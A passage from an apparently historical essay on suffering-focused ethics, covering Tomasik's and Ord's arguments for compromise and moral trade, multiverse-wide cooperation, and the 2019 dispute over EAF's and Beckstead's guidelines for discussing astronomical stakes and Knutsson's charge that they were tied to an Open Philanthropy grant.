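Tomasik also worried about his cause's reputation. The Unabomber, who killed people with letter bombs, had made critics of technology easy to smear, and violent activists had done the same to the animal movement. Nearly everyone already wants less suffering, but he feared an aggressive campaign could turn "suffering reducer" into an insult. If relations were friendly, supporters of settlement would also take his ideas seriously and help him think about what the future might hold.

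Tomasik's argument from game theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game against each other repeatedly. The most successful programs were never the first to betray, though they retaliated when the other side did. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should not be the first to act against the settlers, but could withdraw their cooperation for a while if the settlers made no concessions. This analogy is weaker than his point about reputation, because the programs could all hurt one another equally, whereas a few essayists had little cooperation to withdraw.

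Carl Shulman, who had argued that pleasure and pain probably take the same energy to produce, encouraged Tomasik to think about cooperation. Tomasik resisted at first and then decided that Shulman was right.

### Dividing the gains

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) explained where the benefits of a deal come from, using the example of two movements racing to build the first AI able to take over the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitats. Each movement has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, so its expected value without a deal is 50.

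The two sides can do better because they don't care equally about every animal. The ecologists might mind losing termites much less than losing elephants, and some might accept lifelike robots in place of real animals, or simulations that leave out the painful parts. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik thought both sides might then get about 60 for certain.

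For an unequal contest he used the formula *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' score and *E* the ecologists'. The ecologists lose little from the welfarists' early gains and more from later ones. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so that fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, here (*W* − 20) × (*E* − 80). The product is largest at about *W* = 33 and *E* = 89, where the welfarists gain 13 points and the ecologists 9.

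The outcome of a compromise still depends mostly on each side's power, as Tomasik admitted with the phrase "might makes right". He therefore warned against settling too early. He expected concern about wild animals to grow, and compared its supporters to the founders of a young company who might get a better price by selling later.

Another of his examples is a smaller bargain than dividing a galaxy. A company trains robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. Campaigners demand a ban, and the legislature eventually allows the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. The 2015 German paper on AI by Mannino, Metzinger and others recommended ethics committees for some research on brain-like AI, a milder version of the same idea.

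Some agents have no reason to compromise. Tomasik imagined one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If it controlled all the matter, *M*, it could build a brain worth *M*². A 50% chance of getting all the matter is worth *M*²/2 to this agent, but a guaranteed half is worth only *M*²/4, so it prefers to gamble. He thought such agents were rare. Ordinary people may be a bigger obstacle when they regard something as sacred. Offering them money for it can make them less willing to give way, though they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another.

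### Helping when it is cheap

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) recommends that, in everyday dealings, people help those with other values when the help matters a lot to the recipients and requires little sacrifice, and stop if the recipients work against them.

In the example, fans of two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, each run a booth at a fair and think the other's program harmful. An hour spent on one's own booth brings 15 new sign-ups. An hour spent helping to organise the fair brings 10 to each side. Each side counts its own sign-ups and subtracts half of its rival's.

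| | Vi helps the fair | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps the fair | Emacs 10, Vi 10 | Emacs −2.5, Vi 20 |
| Emacs works on its booth | Emacs 20, Vi −2.5 | Emacs 7.5, Vi 7.5 |

Emacs scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever Vi does. The same is true for Vi, so each ends up with 7.5 points when both could have had 10 by helping each other. An effective altruist who asks only which use of an hour has the highest value will make this mistake, because that question leaves out how the rival responds. Helping can also bring later benefits, since the fair may take place again next year and people remember who helped.

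Much of this depends on others noticing, so the Center on Long-Term Risk page warns against cheating in secret, since one slip could ruin a reputation and deceit tends to show. It recommends becoming a person who actually wants to help, while conceding that "maybe there is a little bit of faith to it". It also cites President Obama's concessions to Republicans as a case where cooperation failed, saying they brought nothing in return.

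Under this rule, suffering reducers should accept space settlement, and people who want settlement should work on making it humane and well governed rather than more likely. The second demand is heavy, because people who accepted Bostrom's reasoning would have to give up raising the probability of a long future, which they thought was the most valuable thing a person could do.

### Moral trade in Oxford

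Toby Ord, who had tried to argue his friends out of negative utilitarianism, reached similar conclusions about bargaining. In 2008 he pointed out that charities for and against gun control could agree to cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause both supported. Tomasik quoted this in 2013 and wondered why nobody did it.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) named the idea and defined it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something he or she considers far more important.

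Trade can work even between people who want opposite things. For example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to campaign for it. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they can agree to donate it there instead. This can make sense even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two campaign donations as a net gain of $500 for their side. They should still trade if each considers a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

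People have tried such compromises in American politics. In the 2000 and 2004 elections, websites let supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of the Democratic candidate in safe ones. A federal appeals court later found such swaps lawful. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to cancel out opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

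Ord worried more about trust than about law. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, or each can put down a deposit that they lose if they break the agreement. But she can't check whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway, and he may not know himself. Ord called this a problem of counterfactual trust and thought it harder to solve than cheating because no contract can cover it.

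### When the bargain breaks down

Either of Ord's two problems of trust can ruin the bargain over space. In the invented example, the safeguards were worth 20 and had a 50% chance of being put in place. If that chance falls below 5%, the bargain is worth less than 1, and a fight with a 1% chance of victory is better.

A deal can achieve less when the other side already behaves well. If there were a 45% chance that the settlers would install the safeguards anyway, suffering reducers could expect 9 points without doing anything, and the bargain would add only 1. Fighting would be worth 1 + 99% × 9 = 9.91, almost as much as the bargain's 10, as long as it did not make the settlers less likely to install the safeguards.

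Enforcement is especially difficult here because the largest concessions lie so far in the future. Once one faction controls everything, nobody is left to hold it to its promises. Tomasik considered a government for our supercluster of galaxies that would meet at its centre. Representatives would need 55 million years to arrive as radio signals, and their decisions would take as long to travel back. A distant galaxy might destroy any inspectors sent with those decisions. He therefore thought the factions should agree before the first probes left, perhaps by loading every probe with the same compromise. Even this would require digital minds to keep their goals unchanged for billions of years, which he doubted they could do.

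Ord added that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't hurt anyone's reputation, most consequentialist theories require a person to break it whenever that has better results. This is awkward for utilitarians on either side, because people who believe in keeping promises for its own sake make better trading partners. He also saw that paying people to behave well gives them a reason to behave badly first. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop. This resembles the extortion problem that surrogate goals are meant to solve, although Ord expected people to stop making offers if they did more harm than good.

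### Cooperation with agents in other universes

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a reason to cooperate that requires neither trust nor enforcement. His short statement of it appears in the institute's 2014 article, which he later helped to extend. He developed it at length in a 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation.

One argument for compromise starts with a prisoner's dilemma that two people play only once. If the other player reasons exactly as you do, she will probably make the same choice. Your decision to cooperate is then evidence that she will cooperate too, although it doesn't cause her to. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking "superrationality" in 1983.

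Let *q* be the probability that the other side at the fair makes the same choice as you. Helping is worth 10*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) on average, and working on your own booth is worth 7.5*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Helping is therefore worth more only if the two sides are similar enough that *q* is above 0.9.

Oesterheld doubted that people are usually that similar. For example, choosing to save a stranger from drowning may not make it more likely that others would save you, because you probably already know that people don't think about superrationality when they decide whether to jump into the water.

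He then extends the argument beyond Earth. If the universe is large enough, or there are many universes, there are probably agents somewhere who think about decisions exactly as you do but want different things. Some of them care about what happens on Earth, and you may care about what happens where they are. If you give their values some weight here, that is evidence that they give yours some weight there. Like the ecologists and welfarists, each side can help the other where it gives up little by doing so, without communicating.

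A suffering reducer who accepted this idea would pay more attention to what other people value, and would support moral reflection and tolerance of different moral views. It would also matter that our descendants take the idea seriously, because they should be better at working out what distant agents want.

The main doubt is whether the required correlation exists. Oesterheld's own example of the drowning stranger shows how easily it fails among humans, and nobody can observe the distant agents to check whether their decisions correlate with ours more closely. Many decision theorists would object even if the correlation existed, because they hold that a choice should depend only on what it causes, and a choice on Earth causes nothing in another universe.

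The argument also depends on an unusual kind of concern. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a later essay on the EA Forum, says it applies to people who would care most about effects beyond the part of the universe we can influence, if they could have large enough effects there. The essay describes its conclusions as speculative and says future people will be better placed to act on them because they will know more about what other agents value. Suffering reducers who find this argument too strange still have Tomasik's reasons to cooperate with the people around them.

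### Whether to spread one's own values

A group that plans to compromise must also decide whether to keep recruiting. In April 2013, before he wrote about gains from trade, Tomasik argued in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that altruists with unusual values should spend their effort on spreading them.

He considered the position of Bob, who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", another name for Shulman's hedonium. Let *P* be the probability that humans settle space, *N* the number of people competing to shape the result, and *U* the number who want utilitronium. Everything else is worth almost nothing to Bob, so the future is worth roughly *P* × *U*/*N* to him. Raising *P* by 1% would benefit him as much as raising *U* by 1%.

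Changing the probability of extinction is much harder than increasing the tiny number of utilitronium supporters. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, and governments will spend billions to prevent it, so Tomasik thought that an organisation with a budget of millions would be lucky to change the probability by 0.1%. The same money might increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 5%, which would do Bob fifty times as much good. This advantage disappears as the group grows. If 50 million people already wanted utilitronium, winning over another 50,000 would also be an increase of only 0.1%.

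Tomasik made the case for Bob although he didn't share Bob's goal. The same arithmetic applies to anyone with a rare value, including people who want to prevent suffering.

Paul Christiano, who had doubted that direct attempts to shape the far future were the best option, replied on 13 June. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) thought it far-fetched that activists could permanently change society's values, and not particularly desirable even if they could. Others were persuaded by the argument that the contest is zero-sum. As Baumann summarised it in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, each group's campaign prompts its opponents to campaign as well, and nothing changes overall. Bob's calculation has the same flaw as the calculation about the booths, because it treats *U* as something that only Bob can affect.

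Tomasik later put a note at the top of his essay saying he disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged defection in prisoner's dilemmas. He had at first resisted Christiano's arguments, as he had Shulman's. He still thought that people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them find out what they care about, but that pure self-promotion wasted resources that could go to projects everyone wanted.

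Tomasik developed the distinction that July in his essay on gains from trade, where he contrasted evidence and clear reasoning with deceptive images, ominous music and smears. An open-minded person gains from hearing a good argument against the death penalty. But the listener decides what counts as fair persuasion. Tomasik imagined a farmer who believes in slavery and does not want his mind changed, so even a sound argument against slavery harms him by his own standards. Tomasik thought a compromise would still leave society more than 99% opposed to slavery, because slavery's opponents have almost all the power.

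In 2017 Baumann defended more advocacy than Tomasik's note allowed. He argued that few values are exact opposites and that nobody wants to minimize total well-being. Encouraging people to care about more kinds of beings harms hardly anyone, even if many disagree. Advocacy may also work if it persuades only a small minority. Societies with little concern for farm animals still require slaughterhouses to stun them, and he thought such basic rules prevent a large share of the suffering that would otherwise happen. He considered advocacy promising, though he suspected shaping new technology could achieve more if someone found a reliable way to do it.

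His defence works better for some of the values he wanted to spread than for others. A supporter of space settlement can accept concern for animals without giving up much. But people who come to believe that creating happy people has no value may no longer see a reason to bring about the future that Bostrom and Beckstead hoped for. Baumann listed suffering-focused ethics among the views worth promoting, and Christiano's objection applies most directly to it.

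## Relations with Oxford, the rationalists and Open Philanthropy

In 2017 Baumann still thought it worthwhile to spread suffering-focused ethics. In the summer of 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which ran the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), asked writers to say less in public about the future being bad overall, as its part of an agreement with organisations that prioritised preventing extinction. That summer EAF also received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to those organisations. Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, came to suspect that EAF had kept quiet in return for the money.

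### Contact before 2018

People in the two camps had been talking for years. In April 2011 members of Felicifia, the utilitarian forum, debated the question *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* Jesper Östman thought a negative utilitarian's answer should depend on how much alien life there is, because species that never leave their planets might be suffering in astronomical numbers. That December a question from Rob Wiblin prompted Tomasik to write his essay on the same problem. Wiblin interviewed him the next year for 80,000 Hours, the Oxford careers project, and Carl Shulman persuaded him to cooperate with people who wanted to settle space.

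Kaj Sotala had ties to both the suffering-focused strand and the rationalists. The Future of Life Institute recommended $20,000 for a project of his in 2015, and *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) lists him as a researcher at FRI with an e-mail address at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's own record, *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, gives his affiliation as Theiss Research. Sotala reasoned that an AI would need concepts like ours before it could respect our values. He planned to test whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could produce the concepts in which people express their morals. The project summary doesn't mention suffering, and any alignment researcher of the time could have proposed the project.

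Sotala's team was one of 37 that the Future of Life Institute funded, and most of the projects were due to start by September, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Elon Musk was the programme's main backer. The institute gave £1 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, using money from Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). This was more than fifty times Sotala's grant.

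In December 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that until 2018 there had been "little collaboration" between people focused on existential risk and those focused on s-risks. It regretted this because the two groups shared many philosophical views and an interest in AI, and it thought its research had received less attention as a result.

People from the two groups had already argued online, interviewed one another and spoken at the same conferences. Poker players whom the Swiss had recruited had also given money to MIRI and to Bostrom's institute. But neither these donations nor Sotala's grant, which paid one person for a project on human values, brought researchers from Basel and Oxford together.

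EAF says it spent about four years trying to change this. It visited other research groups and repeatedly asked for feedback on its work. In response, it cut back on public moral advocacy to focus on s-risk research, which it considered more pressing anyway, and encouraged others who cared about s-risks to do the same.

### What each side feared and wanted

People working to prevent extinction had reason to worry about suffering-focused ethics. If the long future has negative value, extinction would be an improvement, and a reader who took that conclusion literally might try to cause it or hinder efforts to prevent it. Someone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that nearly all value lies in the future would consider this about the worst effect an essay could have.

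Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had a milder version of the same worry. In *Effective Altruism Foundation*, its notice of the 2019 grant, it wrote that it shared the wish to prevent suffering, but that such speculative work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, though unambiguously positive about some of the projects.

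The suffering-focused side complained mainly of being left out. In an October 2019 essay, *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) reviewed a university syllabus that the Centre for Effective Altruism had compiled for lecturers. Its module on the far future listed seven texts, three of them by the centre's own trustees. He thought that all but one, a survey of population ethics, essentially agreed on the ethics, and he wrote that even the survey left out pessimistic philosophers such as Christoph Fehige and David Benatar. He found similar omissions in a handbook, a policy report and a journal article on biosecurity. The policy report acknowledged reasonable disagreement but cited only Beckstead's thesis, which argues for the disputed view.

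Knutsson has a point here, since none of the texts in that module defends the view that creating happy people is neutral. A student could encounter the view in the survey or through its critics, but not in an argument by someone who holds it. It is much harder to tell from a reading list whether this was planned, as he suspects, or resulted from people citing what they knew and liked.

Knutsson also recalls that Lukas Gloor and William MacAskill once discussed a compromise on values, under which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or perhaps three times as important as happiness. In Ord's classification, this is weak negative utilitarianism with *w* at 2 or 3. He was unsure of the number and does not know whether they reached an agreement.

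EAF hoped for regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and a better chance of attracting talented staff and large donors. It also expected that if outsiders came to associate it with hopes for extinction, they would shut it out of work on AI alignment and treat it as a "despised group", the phrase Tomasik had used in his essay when he warned against antagonising supporters of space settlement.

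### A pair of guidelines

In March 2019 EAF drafted *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, which advised people who wrote about reducing suffering in the far future (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges, EAF's co-directors, wrote the guidelines with colleagues including Gloor and David Althaus. In response, Nick Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) for organisations in the movement that wrote about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a high moral priority. Beckstead was by then a program officer at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he had argued with Adriano Mannino about the value of the future on LessWrong in 2013.

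| | Vollmer and colleagues | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|
| Last updated | 10 September 2019 | 3 July 2019 |
| Intended readers | Anyone writing about reducing suffering in the far future, in books, blogs, talks or scholarly work | Mainly effective altruist organisations |
| Works suggested to readers | Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill, Shulman, Ord and others | Althaus and Gloor, Daniel, Sotala and Gloor |
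| People to contact for feedback | Vollmer or Gloor | Vollmer or Gloor |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty or truth | Choose honesty | Choose truth |

Both documents contain nearly the same passage against violence. Beckstead and EAF refused to welcome anyone who carried out or advocated serious violence in the name of doing good, and asked readers to report such people. Beckstead supplied examples for both, such as someone who robs a bank at gunpoint to donate the money. EAF knew of no actual case.

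### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Vollmer and colleagues reasoned that a reader becomes much more likely to do harm if he or she holds three beliefs at once:

1. On its present course, civilisation will probably produce more that is bad than good.
2. One should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, even against common-sense rules and the views of most other people.
3. One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

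Someone who holds only the first belief may be gloomy but will respect other people's wish to live. Someone who holds the second and third but expects a wonderful future has no reason to want it to end. Someone who holds all three might decide to sabotage efforts to prevent extinction.

EAF already argued against the second belief. It did not want to discourage the third in general, because effective altruism depends on people acting on their conclusions. It therefore proposed to advocate the first belief less, since its own publications might be spreading it.

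To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people read about s-risks, 20% of them believe that the future will be bad, 10% take ideas literally and 1% would act alone against everyone else. If these traits were independent, about two readers would have all three. Essays that raised the share who believe the future will be bad to 40% would double that number to four. Halving the share who would act alone would bring it back to two.

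These beliefs are probably not independent, since people drawn to one may well be drawn to the others, so the true number could be higher. But the example also shows a difficulty with EAF's choice. The second and third beliefs are attitudes to action, whereas the first is partly a forecast, and it may be correct. Discouraging people from acting alone doesn't hinder research, but asking researchers to say less about whether the future will be bad means that fewer people will find out if it is.

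EAF also thought that any attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire and leave more suffering than before, which even a convinced pessimist could accept as a reason not to try.

### What EAF asked writers to do

The main advice was to write about practical ways of reducing s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers were to consider whether anyone might conclude that causing extinction could be a good idea, including after the idea had been distorted in retelling. They were to be especially careful with texts that draw attention to the option of destroying the world. The section with this warning links to Metzinger's essay about a benevolent AI that concludes humanity would be better off not existing, and to Knutsson's paper comparing arguments about world destruction. EAF suggested circulating such material privately among researchers,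 which it had already done successfully.

EAF advised anyone who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments on the other side, and said they might mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. It also advised writers to promote compromise and to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where they were necessary to the argument. When the topic was present-day suffering, EAF thought that appealing to quality of life, or to the fact that everyone dislikes suffering, was more cooperative and more persuasive than mentioning suffering-focused views.

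The request for balance is reasonable, and academic philosophy would be better if more people followed it. The advice to leave out how the future could be bad is harder to defend as balance, because it concerns which conclusions people argue for. EAF added that it wasn't asking anyone to lie or distort their views, but writers can avoid doing either and still leave readers unaware of their own views by choosing another subject.

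### How pessimistic the researchers were

As one of the suggestions for balance, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering believe, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. The best case for working on s-risks, in their opinion, therefore rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it.

This is compatible with Tomasik's estimate of a 70% chance that space settlement would increase suffering, because his figure leaves out happiness and EAF's remark only makes sense if happiness counts. Suppose a settled galaxy contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and would have contained neither if humans had stayed on Earth. Suffering has risen, as Tomasik thought likely, but a classical utilitarian would score that future at 990.

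A weak negative utilitarian who multiplies suffering by 100 would value the same galaxy at zero, and anyone who gives suffering a larger weight would value it below zero. A researcher can therefore share the optimistic forecast and still hold the first of EAF's dangerous beliefs. The remark is a useful reply to readers who imagine that the future will consist mostly of torture, but it doesn't make suffering-focused researchers optimists by their own standards.

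EAF gave no survey or figures to support the word "most", but its claim fits Althaus and Gloor's 2016 paper, which accepted that the future would probably hold more happiness than suffering. If the claim is accurate, the debate was mainly about ethics, although many outsiders thought it was about forecasts.

Tomasik's estimate did not lead him to the actions EAF feared. He pointed out that compromise would also be beneficial in the remaining 30% of cases, where technology prevents more suffering than it causes. A suffering reducer who successfully opposed space settlement would lose that benefit.

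### What Beckstead asked of the other side

Beckstead asked longtermist organisations to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still end up with a badly flawed future, perhaps one containing great suffering. He said this might result from bad cultural legacies, some failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, or a single world power with poor principles. He asked organisations not to give readers the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asked them to say so when an argument assumes that it is very good for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

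Mannino had challenged him on these points in 2013, and now Beckstead was advising his colleagues to state them openly.

One recommendation, in bold because it mattered most to EAF, was that writers should, where appropriate, discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as approaches to alignment designed to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Beckstead said writers should do this only if they felt comfortable with it and thought it would help, their audience was open to unusual ideas, and they followed EAF's guidelines.

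He also told readers that they should not, for the sake of cooperation, treat ideas as more plausible than they found them, cite work that didn't deserve it, or support proposals they thought unpromising.

The organisations that endorsed his guidelines were:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the rationalist community and runs courses in clear thinking
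- MIRI
- Open Philanthropy

Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed the guidelines as individuals. The list of endorsers includes the main Oxford and Californian figures in the debate, among them Ord, who six years earlier had tried to talk his friends out of negative utilitarianism. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford is not on the list, though EAF had named it among the organisations that Beckstead wanted to reach. In a message that Knutsson published, Torges mentioned reservations at the institute and connected them with academics' reluctance to endorse such guidelines.

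### Was the exchange fair?

A reader of EAF's review for 2019 doubted that the two documents required equal sacrifices. The reader argued that classical utilitarians already think astronomical suffering is terrible, so mentioning it does not weaken their position, but suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own ethics and point out how many effective altruists accept those arguments. The reader asked whether Beckstead's document mentioned tranquilism, negative utilitarianism or the view that creating happy people is neutral.

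Vollmer replied that it discusses beliefs important to the suffering-focused side, but gives only flawed futures and s-risks as examples. He thought the two sets of advice were fairly similar, since both asked for moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's main concerns. He also thought that balanced arguments would win over more effective altruists, though he was less sure about people outside effective altruism. He noted that EAF's workshops and early drafts had attracted far more interest than its old articles on ethics.

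The reader came to accept that the deal might be fair, but still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns, which seems right. Beckstead offered attention to s-risks as a practical problem, which helped people trying to prevent them. The deal did little for people trying to persuade others that happiness cannot make up for suffering, because the suffering-focused side had agreed in return to say less about the philosophy.

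The reader therefore wondered whether two organisations might work better, one studying s-risks and the other promoting suffering-focused ethics. The Center for Reducing Suffering now argues openly for suffering-focused ethics, much as the reader had in mind, and has published replies to Ord and to Gustafsson.

The reader also asked whether the guidelines would discourage people from arguing against work on extinction risk, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. Vollmer's short answer was that arguing against such work seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing.

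### The workshops and the grant

EAF held three workshops on s-risks in 2019. The first, in Berlin in March, was for junior researchers. The second, "Preventing disvalue from AI", gathered 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy in the San Francisco Bay Area for two and a half days in May. They came from leading institutes and companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. According to Torges, Beckstead invited a number of them. The third, near London in November, mixed newcomers with more experienced people.

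Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. These are the organiser's own figures from people who had chosen to come, so they are weak evidence about the research that followed. But the guest list alone was a large change from the "little collaboration" of the years before 2018. EAF also reported that it had commented on material by 80,000 Hours, and Torges said it had advised on Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk.

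In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research, general operations and grantmaking. Spread evenly, the grant could cover about half of EAF's $994,000 budget for 2020. Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel investigated the grant. In a notice that doesn't mention the guidelines, Open Philanthropy wrote that a major purpose was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the field to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

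### Knutsson's charge

Knutsson had been an analyst at GiveWell and chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators before joining FRI. By 2019 he was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and still appeared on FRI's website. Torges sent him both guidelines on 18 July 2019. Knutsson objected, asked on 29 July to be removed from the site, and published his essay in October.

He argued that a funder and a grantee had agreed behind the scenes to discourage certain ideas about ethics, and that this corrupted public debate. He wondered whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views. Beckstead had defended the opposite view in his thesis, written one of the guidelines and investigated the grant. EAF's guidelines suggested citing Beckstead's thesis and works by several of his colleagues.

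Anyone can check the documents behind several parts of this account. Both texts exist and carried requests not to share them without permission. Open Philanthropy's own page lists Beckstead's role in the grant. In the message of 18 July, Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", in return for influence on texts that many more people read. On 26 July he asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on world destruction, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges did not pursue it.

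The only source for other parts is Knutsson's account of conversations, which may well be accurate but which nobody else has publicly confirmed. He understood that the guidelines were binding on people EAF employed or funded. Someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. He gathered from a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, and from another conversation that Beckstead had been involved in the part about pessimism.

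Knutsson also described two attempts to influence other people. Torges contacted a philosophy professor who had announced a seminar arguing that extinction might be good overall, but Knutsson does not know what Torges said. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken to someone planning an EA Forum post about Knutsson's paper, and that he might have discouraged the post if it had used the language of world destruction. The post appeared on 6 September with "replacement" in its title.

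In the cases where the outcome is known, nothing was suppressed. The paper came out under its original title and the forum post went up. But nobody can count the essays that people decided not to write. A young researcher hoping for a grant would have had more reason than Knutsson to take the advice and been less likely to complain about it.

### What he inferred about motives

Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had promoted views close to classical utilitarianism, which he had argued could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. He reasoned that if they worried so much about readers acting on dangerous theories, they would also worry about their own. He thought it more likely that they specifically feared killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future, and that Beckstead may also have seen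 a chance to spread his own ethics.

The first half of this is a good objection, but Beckstead's guidelines partly answer it. He warned his own side, the longtermists, that naive consequentialism could lead people to do real harm. He also asked them to discuss moral uncertainty and the "unilateralist's curse", Bostrom's name for the danger that, when many people can each act alone, the one who misjudges the situation most badly will act. Still, he was asking longtermists to add a warning and the other side to advocate its view less.

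No document supports the claim about Beckstead's personal motive. EAF's motive is easier to judge because its caution predates the grant. Tomasik warned against confrontation in the 2011 essay and its updates, long before EAF had a large funder to please, and FRI's 2014 article on being nice to other value systems gave similar advice. Both 2019 guidelines list the article as suggested reading, and EAF's also links to the essay's section on staying cooperative. EAF would probably have wanted some such guidelines anyway, but it is less clear whether it would have written them in that form or sent them to academics it didn't employ.

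There is better evidence that EAF expected the guidelines to bring in money. EAF listed "increased access to large donors" among the benefits of following them. In its review of 2019, it wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. This shows that EAF connected the guidelines with the grant, but not that the grant was conditional on them.

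A funder may reasonably decline to support writing that it considers dangerous, and Open Philanthropy published its wish for more emphasis on shared objectives. The weak point is the secrecy, because someone reading a balanced, hopeful essay on s-risks in the summer of 2019 could not have known that its author might have been following advice from an organisation whose funder had this preference. Publishing both documents in July would have made Knutsson's case much weaker.

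### The questions nobody answered

Knutsson wrote to Open Philanthropy on 31 October and 5 November 2019, and to Torges on 2 and 5 November. His main questions were:

- Did the grant depend, openly or tacitly, on EAF writing or distributing the guidelines?
- Did anyone at Open Philanthropy tell EAF that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger?
- Did Open Philanthropy ask EAF not to endorse the idea that the future will be bad?
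- Did Beckstead edit or comment on EAF's text, or ask it to recommend his thesis? If so, was he acting for his employer?
- Had Open Philanthropy tried to influence what other grantees wrote about ethics?

Knutsson (2019) reported in *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* that a communications officer twice replied that the organisation had nothing to add to its grant page. In *Message exchange with EAF*, Knutsson (2019) reported that Torges first said he could not share further information and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Both accounts are summaries because neither correspondent had answered Knutsson's request to publish their replies. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead directly in January 2020 and had received no reply by the end of the month.

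EAF also refused to give him the July version of its guidelines. He remembered stronger wording in it and thought his criticism might have led EAF to soften the text by September. Nobody outside EAF can check this without the earlier version.

The guidelines answer a small part of the fourth question. A footnote in EAF's text credits Beckstead with the examples of unacceptable violence, so he contributed to the document, but it doesn't show whether he contributed to the passages about pessimism.

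### The replies

EAF answered the wider criticism in its December review, but not Knutsson's questions. It published both sets of guidelines and defended them. It considered itself responsible for ensuring that people who came to care about s-risks through its writings also shared its commitment to cooperation and non-violence. It expected more outside experts to contribute to its research and discussion of the long-term future to become more balanced. EAF wrote that Beckstead had made a substantial effort to get his side to read and endorse his guidelines, and that it had done the same with the most active authors on its own side.

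EAF also listed the guidelines among its mistakes. It thought it should have asked for feedback more systematically, and that its failure to do so had left some people in its network dissatisfied. It had planned to describe the whole effort in its end-of-year report, but now believed it should have published the full text sooner. EAF thus conceded Knutsson's complaint about secrecy but rejected his complaint about the content. It promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and, in the worst case, to give it up.

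Like Knutsson, the reader who had questioned the fairness of the exchange at first took it for a rather one-sided concession in return for grants. That reader thought it looked much better once publication made Beckstead's half visible.

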